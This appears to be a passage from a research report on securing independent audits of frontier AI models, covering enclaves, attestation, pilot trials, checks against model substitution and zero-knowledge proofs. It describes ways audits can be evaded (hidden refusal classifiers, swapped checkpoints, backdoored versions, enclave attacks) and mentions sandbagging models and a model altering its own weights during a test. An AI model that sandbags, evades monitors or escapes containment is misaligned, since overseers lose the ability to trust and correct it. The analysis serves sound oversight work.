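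A neutral body could check the numbers on the developer's behalf. It could be the same independent body that reviews the auditor's code, staffed by people who understand both language models and disclosure control. It would see secrets from both sides, so it would need strong security and income that neither side could cut off. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a controlled exit for results that limits how much of a model anyone could extract, along with three ways of dividing trust between the parties. The part that exposes a model's internals to auditors has been designed but not yet built or tested.

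The rules should be public. The Census Bureau publishes nearly all of its rules but keeps a few parameters secret, because a company that knew p could estimate a rival's sales more closely. Publishing the limits on the type, number and precision of audit results would give a thief little help, and it would let outsiders see whether a developer was stricter with one auditor than with another. The bureau's two levels of review would also suit audits. An officer could approve standard results in hours, and a board could consider unusual or very large requests.

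The US Census Bureau's *FSRDC Disclosure Avoidance Review Procedures* (2024) states that reviewers won't rush a decision to meet a deadline. That rule would not work for audits. An audit before a model's release needs a time limit, and standard results should go out automatically if the checker misses it. Otherwise the developer, or a checker short of staff, could block a finding by doing nothing.

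Auditors also need somewhere to appeal. Griffiths and colleagues describe a British dispute over statistics on abortions after 24 weeks. The Department of Health refused to publish them because it feared that someone could identify the women from such small counts. After a freedom of information request, the High Court ruled that the statistics were anonymous and ordered the department to publish them. The case suggests that even a data owner acting in good faith shouldn't make the final decision about what to release.

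A court would be far too slow for an audit that lasts weeks, so the access agreement would have to name a small panel that could rule within days. If the panel couldn't settle a dispute over an exact figure in time, it could use the Census Bureau's lighter option and release only the direction of the result. The public would then learn that a probe had detected deception more often than chance, even if the developer kept the exact score private.

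## Can secure hardware hide the model from the auditor and the tests from the developer?

When an auditor sends tests to a developer's machine, the developer can read them. A contract can forbid the developer from reading the tests or keeping logs, but the auditor can't check whether the developer complies. With an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), the auditor can rely on the chip maker instead of the developer. An enclave can also protect the developer, which could load its model onto someone else's machine without letting that machine's owner copy the weights.

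Trask and colleagues, who wrote the paper on the Gemini pilot, describe two ways the owner of a computer can cheat a customer: reading the customer's data, or running a different program from the one requested and returning false results. An enclave guards against both, as long as the owner and the chip maker don't collude.

### From a secret in the chip to a signed report

Suppose an auditor wants to run 500 secret test questions on a rented machine whose owner it doesn't trust. The process has six steps:

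1. When making the chip, the manufacturer burns secret numbers into it. The chip derives a private signing key from them, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. Anyone can then check that a signature came from a genuine chip.
2. When the enclave starts, the chip generates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in memory. The machine's owner can inspect the memory but will find only scrambled data. The chip destroys the key when the enclave stops.
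3. As the software loads, each layer measures the next one before starting it. Measuring a program means computing its hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one character of the program changes.
4. The enclave creates another pair of keys, for receiving encrypted messages. The chip signs a report that contains the measurements, the public half of this pair and a random number that the auditor has just sent. The random number shows that the report is fresh and not a copy of an old one.
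5. The auditor checks the signature and compares the measurements with the expected ones.
6. If they all match, the auditor encrypts the questions so that only the holder of the private half can read them, and sends them. The private half never leaves the enclave.

The signed report is called an attestation. Its strength comes from the order of events in the third step. Suppose the machine's owner swaps in an operating system that copies every question to a hidden file. That system could lie about itself, but the layer below it has already recorded its fingerprint. A common way to keep the record is to fold each new fingerprint into a running value m:

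m_new = H(m_old, H(next layer))

where H is the hash function. Software that loads later can add to m but can't restore an earlier value, so it can't remove the evidence of the swap.

The auditor also needs to know which program a fingerprint belongs to, so enclave builders want reproducible builds, in which the same public source code always produces exactly the same file. An auditor can then build the software from source, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the report. Auditors who lack the skill can rely on others to do this, and one honest person who publishes a mismatch is enough to expose a substitution.

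The chip's built-in software is closed, so nobody outside Intel or AMD can rebuild it. Trask and colleagues consider this tolerable because the auditor already relies on the same company's signature. The software is also identical for every customer, which makes it hard to use against a particular auditor. The chip's report includes the software's version, so the auditor can refuse a machine with a known flaw.

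Attestation proves which software is running, but not that the software is safe. If the approved software included a remote login, an administrator could log in and change the program after the auditor had checked the attestation report. Enclave software therefore must not allow remote logins or keyboard and screen access, and it must tightly limit outgoing messages.

Large models also need GPUs, the chips that do most of the arithmetic. NVIDIA's H100 was the first GPU to support enclaves. It can issue its own attestation, and the data travelling between it and the main processor is encrypted.

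### Two owners, one machine

The enclave described so far protects one customer from a cloud company, but an audit has to protect two customers from each other. Trask and colleagues illustrate this with an old puzzle in which two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their fortunes. One of them starts an enclave with a short public program that accepts two numbers, outputs which is larger, deletes both and shuts down. Both check the attestation before sending their numbers. It doesn't matter who starts the enclave, because starting it gives no power over it except to switch it off.

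In an audit, the developer sends weights and the auditor sends questions. The program runs only after both have approved it. Unlike the millionaires' program, this one may have secret code, because the code can reveal the model's architecture or what the auditor is looking for.

Trask and colleagues let each side hide parts of its code. Suppose the developer has a 2,000-line program and hides 50 lines that describe a new kind of attention step. Software in the enclave reads the whole program and certifies that the hidden lines use only operations from an approved list, such as adding or multiplying tables of numbers. None of these operations can write a file or open a network connection, so the hidden lines can't send the auditor's questions anywhere. The approved list doesn't reveal the design, because even a complicated design is built from ordinary arithmetic. OpenMined's PySyft library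 handles the submission and approval of code, and a companion tool called syft-restrict checks the hidden lines.

Hiding code in a secure enclave works better for the developer's code than for the auditor's. The developer's hidden code only has to be prevented from sending data out of the enclave. The auditor's code has to return a result to the auditor, and if that code is hidden, it could put the model's secrets into the result. Trask and colleagues would exclude operations that leak intellectual property from the list the auditor may use, but every probe needs multiplication, which is enough to copy a model's last layer. The developer therefore still needs limits on the results, which the enclave can enforce automatically without anyone at the developer seeing them.

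An approved list of operations also can't guarantee that the answers are the model's own. The developer's hidden code could include a small classifier that recognises hazardous questions and replaces the model's reply with a refusal. Such a classifier needs only multiplication, addition and a few other permitted operations. The score would then be worthless, even though the auditor's questions stayed secret.

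### Rehearsals with public models

Four trials have tested these ideas on language models.

| Trial | Model | Test material | Hardware | What the auditor's code examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic, 2024 | GPT-2 (public) | Five rows of a public biology dataset | An NVIDIA H100 on Microsoft's cloud | Outputs |
| Attestable Audits, 2025 | Llama 3.1 8B, compressed (public) | 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks | Ordinary processors on Amazon's cloud | Outputs |
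| Google DeepMind and partners, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite (closed) | Private prompts from MLCommons and Singapore AISI | An H100 on Google's cloud | Outputs |
| Pour Demain, 2026 | GLM-5.1 (public) | Speed measurements | Eight NVIDIA H200s on Tinfoil's platform | Internals |

The 2024 trial mainly tested whether two organisations could agree on a computation. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes how Anthropic used GPT-2 in place of its own models, and the British institute used the biology questions in place of its confidential tests. Each side also supplied a fake version in the same format. A researcher used the fakes to write the test code, which both sides reviewed. The enclave then received GPT-2 and the biology questions, ran the code and shut down.

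With everyone on one call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the files, running the test and delivering the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4 percent of that time. People spent the rest agreeing on what to run. Participants asked for something simpler, like the padlock that browsers use to mark a secure connection.

In the trial, the researcher could still see GPT-2's whole architecture and Anthropic could still read the institute's test code, according to Beers and Toner. They nevertheless concluded that the basic research problems had been solved and only engineering remained. Their centre at Georgetown University was an early funder of OpenMined, which may have made them optimistic.

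*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to give people outside the audit proof they can check. The enclave computes fingerprints of the model, test code and test data, runs the test in a sandbox, and signs a statement that ties these fingerprints to the result. It then publishes the statement in a public log. A regulator could confirm years later that a particular score came from a particular model file and test, without seeing either.

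The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro enclaves, which had no GPU. It used a model compressed from 16 bits per weight to 4, so that the model would fit in memory and run at a tolerable speed. The table gives the measurements, including accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enclave, 4 processor cores | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
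| No enclave, 4 cores | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| No enclave, 8 cores | $3.01 | 3.54 | 48.6% |
| No enclave, GPU, uncompressed model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The enclave slowed the model by only about 10 percent, but it more than doubled the cost because the team had to rent a larger machine to get the same number of cores. Schnabl and colleagues report that doing without a GPU cost 21.7 times as much as using one, but that figure is for processors outside the enclave. By their prices, a token from the enclave cost about 48 times as much as one from the GPU. At 1.84 tokens per second, generating 1.5 million tokens would take more than nine days, compared with about two hours on the GPU.

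Compression also weakens the audit. The enclave can prove that the small model came from the large one, but not that the two behave alike. On a safety test of 500 prompts, the compressed model gave 12 toxic answers and the full model gave 13. But the compressed model scored more than 7 percentage points lower on MMLU, so an auditor looking for dangerous knowledge could underestimate what the full model knows.

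### Gemini in a sealed machine

The Gemini pilot was the first of these trials in which both sides had real secrets. Google DeepMind provided Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights are not public. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds benchmarks, provided prompts that no model had processed, from the reserve set of its AILuminate safety benchmark. They were written to elicit help with weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime, among other things. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) encrypted the prompts, sent them to the enclave and decrypted the model's replies, which its staff then judged. Singapore AISI then ran its own private prompts, written to elicit content harmful specifically in Singapore.

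OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* states that neither evaluator could see the weights, and that Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the replies. Hiding the replies matters because they could reveal the prompts.

The paper shows that the arrangement can work, but it doesn't help anyone judge Gemini because it reports neither scores nor the number of prompts the evaluators ran. Its figure for the slowdown, less than 5 percent, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA blog post, not from the trial. Staff from all participating organisations co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an outside assessment.

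It reports three weaknesses, however. Gemini's code uses some unpublished Google methods, and the team decided that rewriting it with only public ones would be too much work for the project. As a result, AVERI couldn't inspect all the code that handled its prompts, and syft-restrict couldn't check the code against an approved list. Google told AVERI, which accepted this. The confinement of hidden code, the most original part of the design, was therefore incomplete in the one trial that needed it.

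Outsiders also cannot fully reproduce the operating system that ran in the enclave. Google publishes the system's source code and expected fingerprints, and an outside party has validated the build process. But each build includes private signing keys, so nobody else can produce an identical file. Finally, the evaluators relied on Google's own services to sign and verify the attestation report.

Google therefore owned the model, the cloud and the service that verified the enclave. The usual argument for enclaves is much weaker when the cloud company also made the model under test. That argument is that a cloud company would have to collude with a chip maker to cheat a customer, and has little reason to. Google would still have found it hard to read the prompts, and the model server communicated with the rest of the software through a channel inside the machine, not over the network. But an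 auditor who suspected the developer of wanting to cheat would need stronger assurance than these protections provide.

The pilot is more convincing as protection against accidental leaks than against deliberate cheating. Test questions often end up in training data because someone kept a log and someone else later used it. An enclave that keeps no log and shuts down after the test prevents this, even if the model's developer owns the enclave.

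Trask and colleagues also speculate that an enclave could help contain an advanced model during a test. They suggest that if the model altered its own weights or the software around it, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would halt. That would require the enclave to keep measuring itself as it runs. But the attestation they describe records software as it loads, and in their remote login example, an administrator changes the program after the report is sent.

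### Looking inside a large model

None of these three trials examined activations. Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, ran one that did, led by Alejandro Tlaie, who had earlier written with Jimmy Farrell about secure access to internals. McCann-Sayles and Verma summarise the measurements from Pour Demain's technical brief. Their company, Tinfoil, sells enclaves and supplied those used in the trial.

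The trial ran GLM-5.1, with its 744 billion weights, on eight H200 GPUs, and used vLLM-Lens to record activations. When Schnabl and colleagues wrote their paper in 2025, they listed the lack of support for several GPUs as a limit of enclaves, so this was a considerable advance. Pour Demain also demonstrated controls on who may use the system and what may leave it. Its wider design would let an auditor record activations, steer the model, compute gradients with respect to the input, and see which "experts" handle each token. (In a model like GLM-5.1, each token passes through only some of the network's parts, and these parts are called experts.)

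McCann-Sayles and Verma report that the enclave slowed this work by 33 to 38 percent, compared with only about 5 to 7 percent for ordinary use of a model. The difference comes mostly from how the tool runs the model.

A GPU runs instructions sent by the main processor, and producing one token takes hundreds of them. To save time, vLLM normally records the sequence once and then replays it for each token with a single instruction. vLLM-Lens relies on small pieces of Python that copy the activations as each layer finishes. These don't run during a replay, so the tool turns recording off and the processor issues every instruction separately, which is called eager mode.

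Eager mode is slower than using a recording on any machine, and an enclave increases the difference. The GPU calculates at nearly full speed inside an enclave, but everything that passes between it and the CPU has to be encrypted. If a token takes 500 instructions and encryption adds 2 microseconds to each transmission, eager mode adds 1 millisecond per token because it sends the instructions one at a time. A recording adds 2 microseconds because it sends them all together.

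The trial separated the effect of eager mode from that of the tool:

| Configuration | Time without enclave | Time with enclave | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary vLLM with recording | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% (GLM-5.1: 6.7%) |
| Eager mode without vLLM-Lens | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| Eager mode with vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% (GLM-5.1: 33.4%) |

Eager mode alone raised the enclave's overhead from 11.1 to 33.1 percent, and copying the activations added only about 5 percentage points. McCann-Sayles and Verma label only two of the percentages as GLM-5.1's, so the times appear to come from a second model, which they don't name. The best single figure for GLM-5.1 is therefore 33.4 percent.

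The percentages also understate the total slowdown, because both runs being compared use eager mode. For the unnamed model, the tool alone made the model about 3.5 times slower. With the enclave on as well, it took 4.9 times as long as ordinary vLLM. An earlier speed test of vLLM-Lens found a slowdown of only about 20 percent, perhaps because it generated 1,000 replies and could process many of them at once, so that each instruction handled many tokens. An auditor with a large set of transcripts could probably also process many at once.

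McCann-Sayles and Verma say that vLLM could use eager mode only for the layers under study and replay the rest, which would be a more direct fix. Goyal and colleagues got most of the benefit for lie detection from a single layer, so this could remove much of the delay. Even without it, an audit that normally takes two hours of compute would take about ten, which is acceptable if the auditor has a week.

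### How much slower are enclaves in general?

Published figures for the slowdown in ordinary use vary with the model and the chip. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (2024) found that the H100's generation of chips lost less than 7 percent of performance on most language model queries, and almost none with larger models and longer texts. For Blackwell, the next generation, NVIDIA promised "nearly identical throughput", but Tinfoil (2026) found no public measurements before publishing its own in June 2026.

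Phala, another company that sells enclave computing, reports larger losses on the B300, a Blackwell chip. Models that use every weight for every token lost 13 to 22 percent of their speed, and mixture-of-experts models lost up to 25 percent. Phala has little commercial reason to exaggerate these losses. It explains that the losses are growing because faster chips shorten the calculations but not the encrypted transfers, which then take up a larger share of the time. The same software lost about 10 percent of its speed on a slower NVIDIA chip and about 26 percent on the B300.

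These losses hardly matter to an auditor, though they do matter to a company that serves millions of customers. Phala found that loading a model of 120 billion weights into an enclave took 287 seconds. An auditor loads the model once, and both of OpenMined's trials suggest that legal agreements and code review will take far longer.

### A closed model, examined from the inside

The Gemini pilot kept a closed model hidden but examined only its outputs. The GLM-5.1 trial examined internals, but anyone can download that model's weights. No published trial appears to have examined the internals of a closed model while keeping it hidden. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the programme for an event held with Pour Demain on 16 November, still describes a European pilot as a proposal. It also advertises an overhead of 5 to 7 percent for a 744-billion-weight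 model, which matches the figure for ordinary use of GLM-5.1, not for recording its activations.

Goodfire's work at OpenAI gives outsiders access to a closed model's internals. But OpenAI hasn't described the work as using enclaves, and Goodfire isn't hiding tests from OpenAI's researchers, so secrecy for both sides is still missing.

A combined trial would be harder than either trial alone. In the Gemini pilot, the enclave released only the kind of text that any customer can get from the model. If the auditor's code could read activations, the enclave would have to stop it from sending out enough of them to reconstruct the weights. The GLM-5.1 trial could demonstrate such controls, but no secret would have been lost if they failed.

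The hooks would also have to attach to code that the auditor may not see. If the developer's hidden code labels a vector as coming from the middle of the model, the auditor can't confirm this by reading it. A control test, such as a probe for the reply's language, could still succeed if the developer passed on real activations from a different layer.

Size is another obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite ran on a single chip with 80 gigabytes of memory, from which the public can infer that the model is probably no larger than that. At one byte per weight, a model with a trillion weights takes up more than 12 such chips. Trask and colleagues plan to extend their system to clusters of many machines with encrypted connections, and to hide the architecture by letting auditors write instructions that the system carries out later, much as NDIF does. GLM-5.1 needed eight GPUs, so there is some precedent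 for running larger models.

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, proposes an architecture for this missing case. The model sits in an enclave, and a standard "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" between the model and the controlled exit for results gives auditors signals from inside the model without exposing the weights. The intended uses include finding abilities that the model is suppressing, covert mechanisms, and hazardous knowledge that the developer tried to remove but didn't fully eliminate.

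Developers would only have to connect their models to such an interface once, and auditors could write one program for several companies. The enclave could also destroy an auditor's probe when it shuts down, so the auditor wouldn't have to trust the developer to delete it.

The paper describes the enclave technology as ready for production, but not the interface, and recommends a small pilot facility. Google found it too difficult to make even a small Gemini model's code fully checkable for a test of outputs, which suggests that connecting the interface to a real model will be the hardest part.

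### When the hardware fails

ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, is more cautious about the underlying technology. Its *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025) says that the technology has vulnerabilities and lacks security certifications, but still adds a significant extra layer of defence. ANSSI claims only that enclaves can complicate attacks by the machine's owner, not that they make such attacks impossible.

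Researchers have found weaknesses in enclaves for years. Some involve side channels, in which an attacker measures something the encryption doesn't hide, such as timing. For example, refusals are often shorter than full answers, so someone who could time each reply might guess which of an auditor's questions the model had refused. Larger systems give an attacker more to measure. After the 2024 trial, Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues warned that the timing of messages between GPUs in a cluster could reveal proprietary details of a model, and called for research on it.

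Other attacks need physical access. Schnabl and colleagues cite a 2025 attack based on memory aliasing, in which the attacker tricks the processor into treating two addresses as separate when they lead to the same place in memory. Later that year, academic teams attacked enclaves on Intel and AMD chips with inexpensive devices placed between the processor and its memory. The most serious result of such an attack is the theft of a signing key, because the attacker can then sign a report for an ordinary computer and the report will pass every check the auditor makes.

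Chip makers can correct some flaws by updating the chip's built-in software, and auditors can then refuse machines with the old version. Other attacks use hardware added to the machine's memory, and Intel and AMD have generally responded to reports of these by saying that their enclaves are not designed to stop them. That position is reasonable when a bank rents computers from a cloud company that locks its buildings and has no interest in the bank's data. In an audit, however, the machine may be in the developer's own data centre, where the people with physical access work for the company whose failings the tests are meant to find.

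Secrets can also leak from a service built on enclaves without anyone breaking a chip. A prompt can leak on its way to the enclave or through a flaw in the approved software inside it. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes an experiment in which the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' prompts to many providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs models only in enclaves. Although a single case proves little, its presence among the three is striking because enclave-only providers handle at most 0.5 percent of OpenRouter's traffic.

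Miller recommends keeping public logs of attestations and code changes so that people can check later what was running on a given day. If someone discovered a flaw six months after an audit, the auditor could use these logs to check whether the enclave had been vulnerable during the audit.

Audits may also benefit from enclaves that companies build for other reasons. According to Miller, OpenAI said in November that it was testing private inference, in which customers' prompts stay hidden from the company that runs the model. Anthropic's white paper on designing such a service describes how to include the chips that run the model, either by using chips with built-in enclave support or by connecting ordinary ones to an enclave on the main processor. A developer that already serves customers this way would have adapted its code and trained its staff, so it could offer auditors a sealed copy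 with much less extra work than Google needed.

Who loses most if the protection fails depends on where the machine is. A successful attack on a machine in the developer's building exposes the auditor's tests but leaves the weights as safe as before, while an attack on the auditor's own machine could expose the weights. Losing the weights is worse, because the auditor can write new tests but the developer can't take back a stolen model. Developers will probably insist on keeping the machine on their own premises or in a cloud they trust. In return, the auditor could ask to inspect the machine beforehand, put tamper-evident seals on it, and name the exact chip in the agreement. With the chip named, a report signed with a key stolen from another chip would fail the check.

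Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on enclaves from several manufacturers. People who distrusted one manufacturer could then rely on another's attestation, and anyone who wanted to fake the result would have to break every enclave. But each enclave would hold the weights and the test questions, so breaking any one of them would be enough to leak both. Repeating the audit is therefore better suited to a developer that publishes its weights and wants to prove a score than to one that needs to keep its weights secret.

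An auditor can also limit the damage by never putting all its prompts into one enclave. MLCommons had not given its reserve prompts to any model before the Gemini pilot, and the pilot used only a selection from the benchmark. If an attack later exposed the selected prompts, the rest would still be usable.

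## How does the auditor know it examined the model that is in use?

An enclave can certify which file it loaded, but not that customers' answers come from the same file. A developer could give the auditor the wrong checkpoint by mistake, since one training run can leave dozens of them. After the audit, it could compress the model to save money, or change the system prompt and filters. It could also deliberately show the auditor a tamer version than its own staff use.

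Customers of AI services already worry that a provider might substitute one model for another. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) considers a provider that advertises a model with 70 billion weights but, intentionally or not, serves one with 8 billion. *API-TAIL* (2026) adds that a provider could use the cheaper model for only a fraction of its answers, so no single answer would reveal the substitution.

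An auditor who reports that a probe scored 0.91 on a developer's model is relying on three claims:

- **Right model:** the developer ran the test on the model that its customers or staff use.
- **Real computation:** the developer put the auditor's transcripts through that model, and didn't invent the scores or reuse old ones.
- **Unaltered result:** the score that reached the auditor is the one the program produced.

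An enclave's signed report supports the claims about the computation and the result. The claim that the auditor examined the model in use is harder to support, as British telecoms experts found.

### The Huawei centre

In November 2010 the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, to check the Chinese company's equipment for British phone and internet networks. Huawei owned the centre, but the staff needed the same security clearance as members of the intelligence services. From 2014 an oversight board led by the head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre supervised the work.

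The experts read the source code that programmers write, but the equipment runs binaries, which other software builds from source code. A finding about the code therefore applies to a network only if the network's binaries came from that code. To check this, the centre had to build each product itself and compare the result with Huawei's release.

It first tried in 2011 and failed. As the HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) explains, a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending only part of the source code. Huawei committed to providing all of it in December 2016 and finished resending it in 2017.

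In 2018, the HCSEC Oversight Board named only one product that the centre could build repeatably, and no British operator had deployed that version yet. The board said it could offer "only limited assurance". A year later, the HCSEC Oversight Board (2019) reported that no operator had been able to deploy the repeatable build, because it depended on software versions that British networks didn't have. Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, and some of its tools could produce different binaries from the same code.

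By the 2020 report, the centre had matched eight builds, but each match was still a special project rather than a normal part of Huawei's process. *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021* (2021) again counted eight builds for the year and noted Huawei's commitment to make all its official releases for British carriers checkable from December 2020. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Huawei did so. City A.M.'s *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* says the government stopped publishing the reports after 2021, and TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence* says it has since ended the committee's work.

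The National Cyber Security Centre blamed this on poor engineering, not interference by the Chinese state. Yearly audits by Ernst & Young found no major problem with the evaluation centre's independence. The board also warned that matching the code to the binary does not show whether the code is any good.

Model auditors have an easier job in one respect, because they can compare files of weights byte for byte without building anything. But developers often convert the weights before serving a model, for example by rounding them or splitting them across chips, and each conversion produces a different file. The auditor should therefore examine the converted file, or the developer should keep a script that reproduces it exactly every time.

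### A fingerprint published in advance

The easiest check is for the developer to publish a hash of the weights before the audit. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same hash, so if the developer later swaps in another model, its hash won't match the published one. At 2 gigabytes per second, hashing a 1.5-terabyte model takes about 12 minutes.

The developer should also publish hashes of the system prompt, the filters and the code that runs the model. A rival could identify a short prompt by hashing thousands of likely prompts and looking for a match. The developer can prevent this by adding a long random string to the prompt before hashing it and giving the string only to the auditor.

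A hash identifies which model the developer claims to use, but doesn't show which one is answering customers. Schnabl and colleagues therefore propose serving customers from enclaves too. The enclave compares the weights with the hash in the audit log and does not start if they differ. Each answer then comes with a signed statement that links the prompt, the answer, the model and its audit score. After an accident, for instance, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court that the car was running the audited model.

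### Comparing the audited copy with the public service

If a developer doesn't serve its model from enclaves, an auditor can send the same prompts to the audited copy and the public service. But two copies of the same model often give different answers, even when both always pick the most likely token.

Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0 if the computer adds the 1 first, because rounding loses it, and 1 if it subtracts first. Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable* that a model's results change with the software and with how many requests the machine processes together. If this changes one token, all the later ones can change too.

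The auditor therefore has to compare the answers statistically. *API-TAIL* measures how surprising each public answer is to the claimed model:

score = (surprisal of the answer − expected surprisal) / standard deviation

An answer's surprisal is −ln of the probability the model gives it. If typical answers to a prompt have a surprisal of 300, with a standard deviation of 20, an answer at 380 scores 4 because it is 4 standard deviations above typical. Legitimate differences in settings, such as a default system prompt, shift all the scores in a batch together. A substitute model produces individual answers that remain unusual at any temperature (the setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens). *API-TAIL* reports that other tests, when they had to allow for the same legitimate differences, had no power to detect a 10 percent substitution from 200 requests.

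The auditor can check this without the weights by having the audited copy score the public service's answers inside an enclave. A developer that recognised the auditor's account could make sure it always got the audited model, so the auditor should collect the answers through ordinary customers' accounts. If only the developer's staff can use a model, the auditor would instead need a random sample of internal logs.

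*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) warns that methods based only on outputs or style often perform poorly at detecting realistic model substitution. They would also miss a backdoored version that gives the same answers as the audited model until someone types the trigger.

Comparing activations is a stricter test. Solberg describes TOPLOC, which hashes features of the activations while a model answers. Someone with the weights can later repeat the computation and check that the features approximately match. In an audit, the enclave that holds the audited copy could run this check.

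### Planting models with known faults

An auditor can use controls to check whether the developer ran the test. Suppose a neutral party makes ten copies of the model, trains three to sandbag and labels all ten at random. The developer runs the auditor's test on each copy and returns the scores. There are 120 ways to choose three copies out of ten, so a developer that invented the scores would have less than a 1 percent chance of guessing the right three.

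Planted faults also test the auditor. If the real scores don't separate the sandbaggers from the rest, a clean result on the actual model is weak evidence that it isn't sandbagging. The UK AI Security Institute's blue team at first misjudged most of its models. With controls, it would have learned that it couldn't reliably identify the sandbaggers before giving a verdict on a real model.

The drawback is that someone has to fine-tune several copies of a very large model without the developer finding out which are which. The developer could identify them by comparing their hashes with the original's, so the neutral party would have to prepare and load the copies inside an enclave. An easier control is to send some transcripts twice under different names. The two scores should nearly agree, and a developer inventing scores would have to notice the duplicates to make them match. But this control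 can't detect whether the developer ran the test on the wrong model.

### Proofs that hide the model

A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing the evidence for it. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (2026) describes how the test data can be the public statement and the model the private evidence. The developer could then prove, without showing the auditor the weights, that a model with a published hash got a certain score on the test.

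To make such a proof, the developer writes the whole computation as equations that the numbers must satisfy. Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues (2024), in *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models*, give one for rounding. To show that a divided by c rounds to b, the developer supplies a remainder r, where r is at least 0 and less than 2c, such that

2a + c = 2c × b + r

For 17 divided by 5, the left side of the equation is 39. The correct answer, 3, leaves a remainder of 9, which is allowed. A false answer of 4 would need a remainder of −1, which is not allowed. A model's computation needs an enormous number of such equations, and the proof system checks them all together without revealing the numbers in them.

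Their system, ZkAudit, proves that the developer trained the committed weights on a committed dataset and that an audit program gave a certain result when run on both. They tested it on small image classifiers and film recommenders. Checking that a dataset of flower photographs contained nothing too similar to a copyright holder's image cost $108, or about 10 cents per photograph. Testing whether changes to the recommender's inputs affected its recommendations cost $8,456, because it required proving the training twice. ZkAudit hides the weights but reveals the architecture.

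Proofs now work for much larger models. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, on a language model with 7 billion weights. Solberg's system, Sable, handles models with 32 billion weights, and he describes an Anthropic system, FlashProve, that handles 400 billion.

| System | Model | What it proves | Proving time | Hides the weights? |
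|---|---|---|---|---|
| ZkAudit | MobileNet v2, an image classifier | One training step on one image | 48 to 328 seconds | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | A sequence of 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | Batches of 24 windows of 1,024 tokens | About 111 tokens per second | Yes |

At FlashProve's speed, a batch takes about 3 minutes and 40 seconds. An audit of 3,000 transcripts of 500 tokens each, with one transcript per window, would need 125 batches, which would take just under eight hours on a single H100. That is practical even in a one-week audit. However, Maverick uses only 16 billion of its weights for each token, and a model that used more weights per token would take longer.

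These systems prove a model's answers but not probe scores. Adding a linear probe should be easy because it needs only one multiplication per activation, while running the model takes billions. A tool such as Lindsey and colleagues' interpretable second model would add far more work.

A bigger difficulty is that the proofs need exact whole-number arithmetic, while developers normally run models with rounded decimals. Solberg therefore had to build an integer version of each model. For Qwen2.5-32B, the integer version's most likely next token differed from the original's at 13.7 percent of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8 and 9.4 percent of positions on two sets of text. Unless the developer also serves the integer version to customers, the proof applies to a slightly different model from the one they use.

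Proofs can also leak a model's weights. Sable's proofs aren't zero-knowledge, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would reveal a closed model's weights. The protocol in *Towards Verifiable AI* needs only milliseconds of computing, but each proof includes some of the weights. FlashProve hides the weights but limits how many batches one commitment can cover. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) removes that limit and checks every answer against a commitment that is fixed when the developer publishes it. It needs about 32 bytes of storage per weight, or nearly 13 terabytes for a model with 400 billion weights.

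With proofs this cheap, an auditor could check the public service as well as the audit. The auditor would pick customers' answers at random after the developer had sent them, and the developer would have to prove that each came from the committed model. If 1 percent came from another model, 300 checks would catch at least one of them with a probability of

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Solberg puts the cost of a 4,096-token proof at 6.4 cents, so 300 proofs would cost about $19 for a model of that size. A closed model would need a system that hides the weights, and the developer would have to keep the prompt and random seed for every answer.

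### Chips that report what they run

Spot checks cover only the answers the auditor can sample. To know what a whole data centre is running, an auditor would need the machines to report it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose putting each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, "guarantee" processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world, read the data and instructions passing through, and sign statements about them. If someone opened the case, the processor would erase its secret keys.

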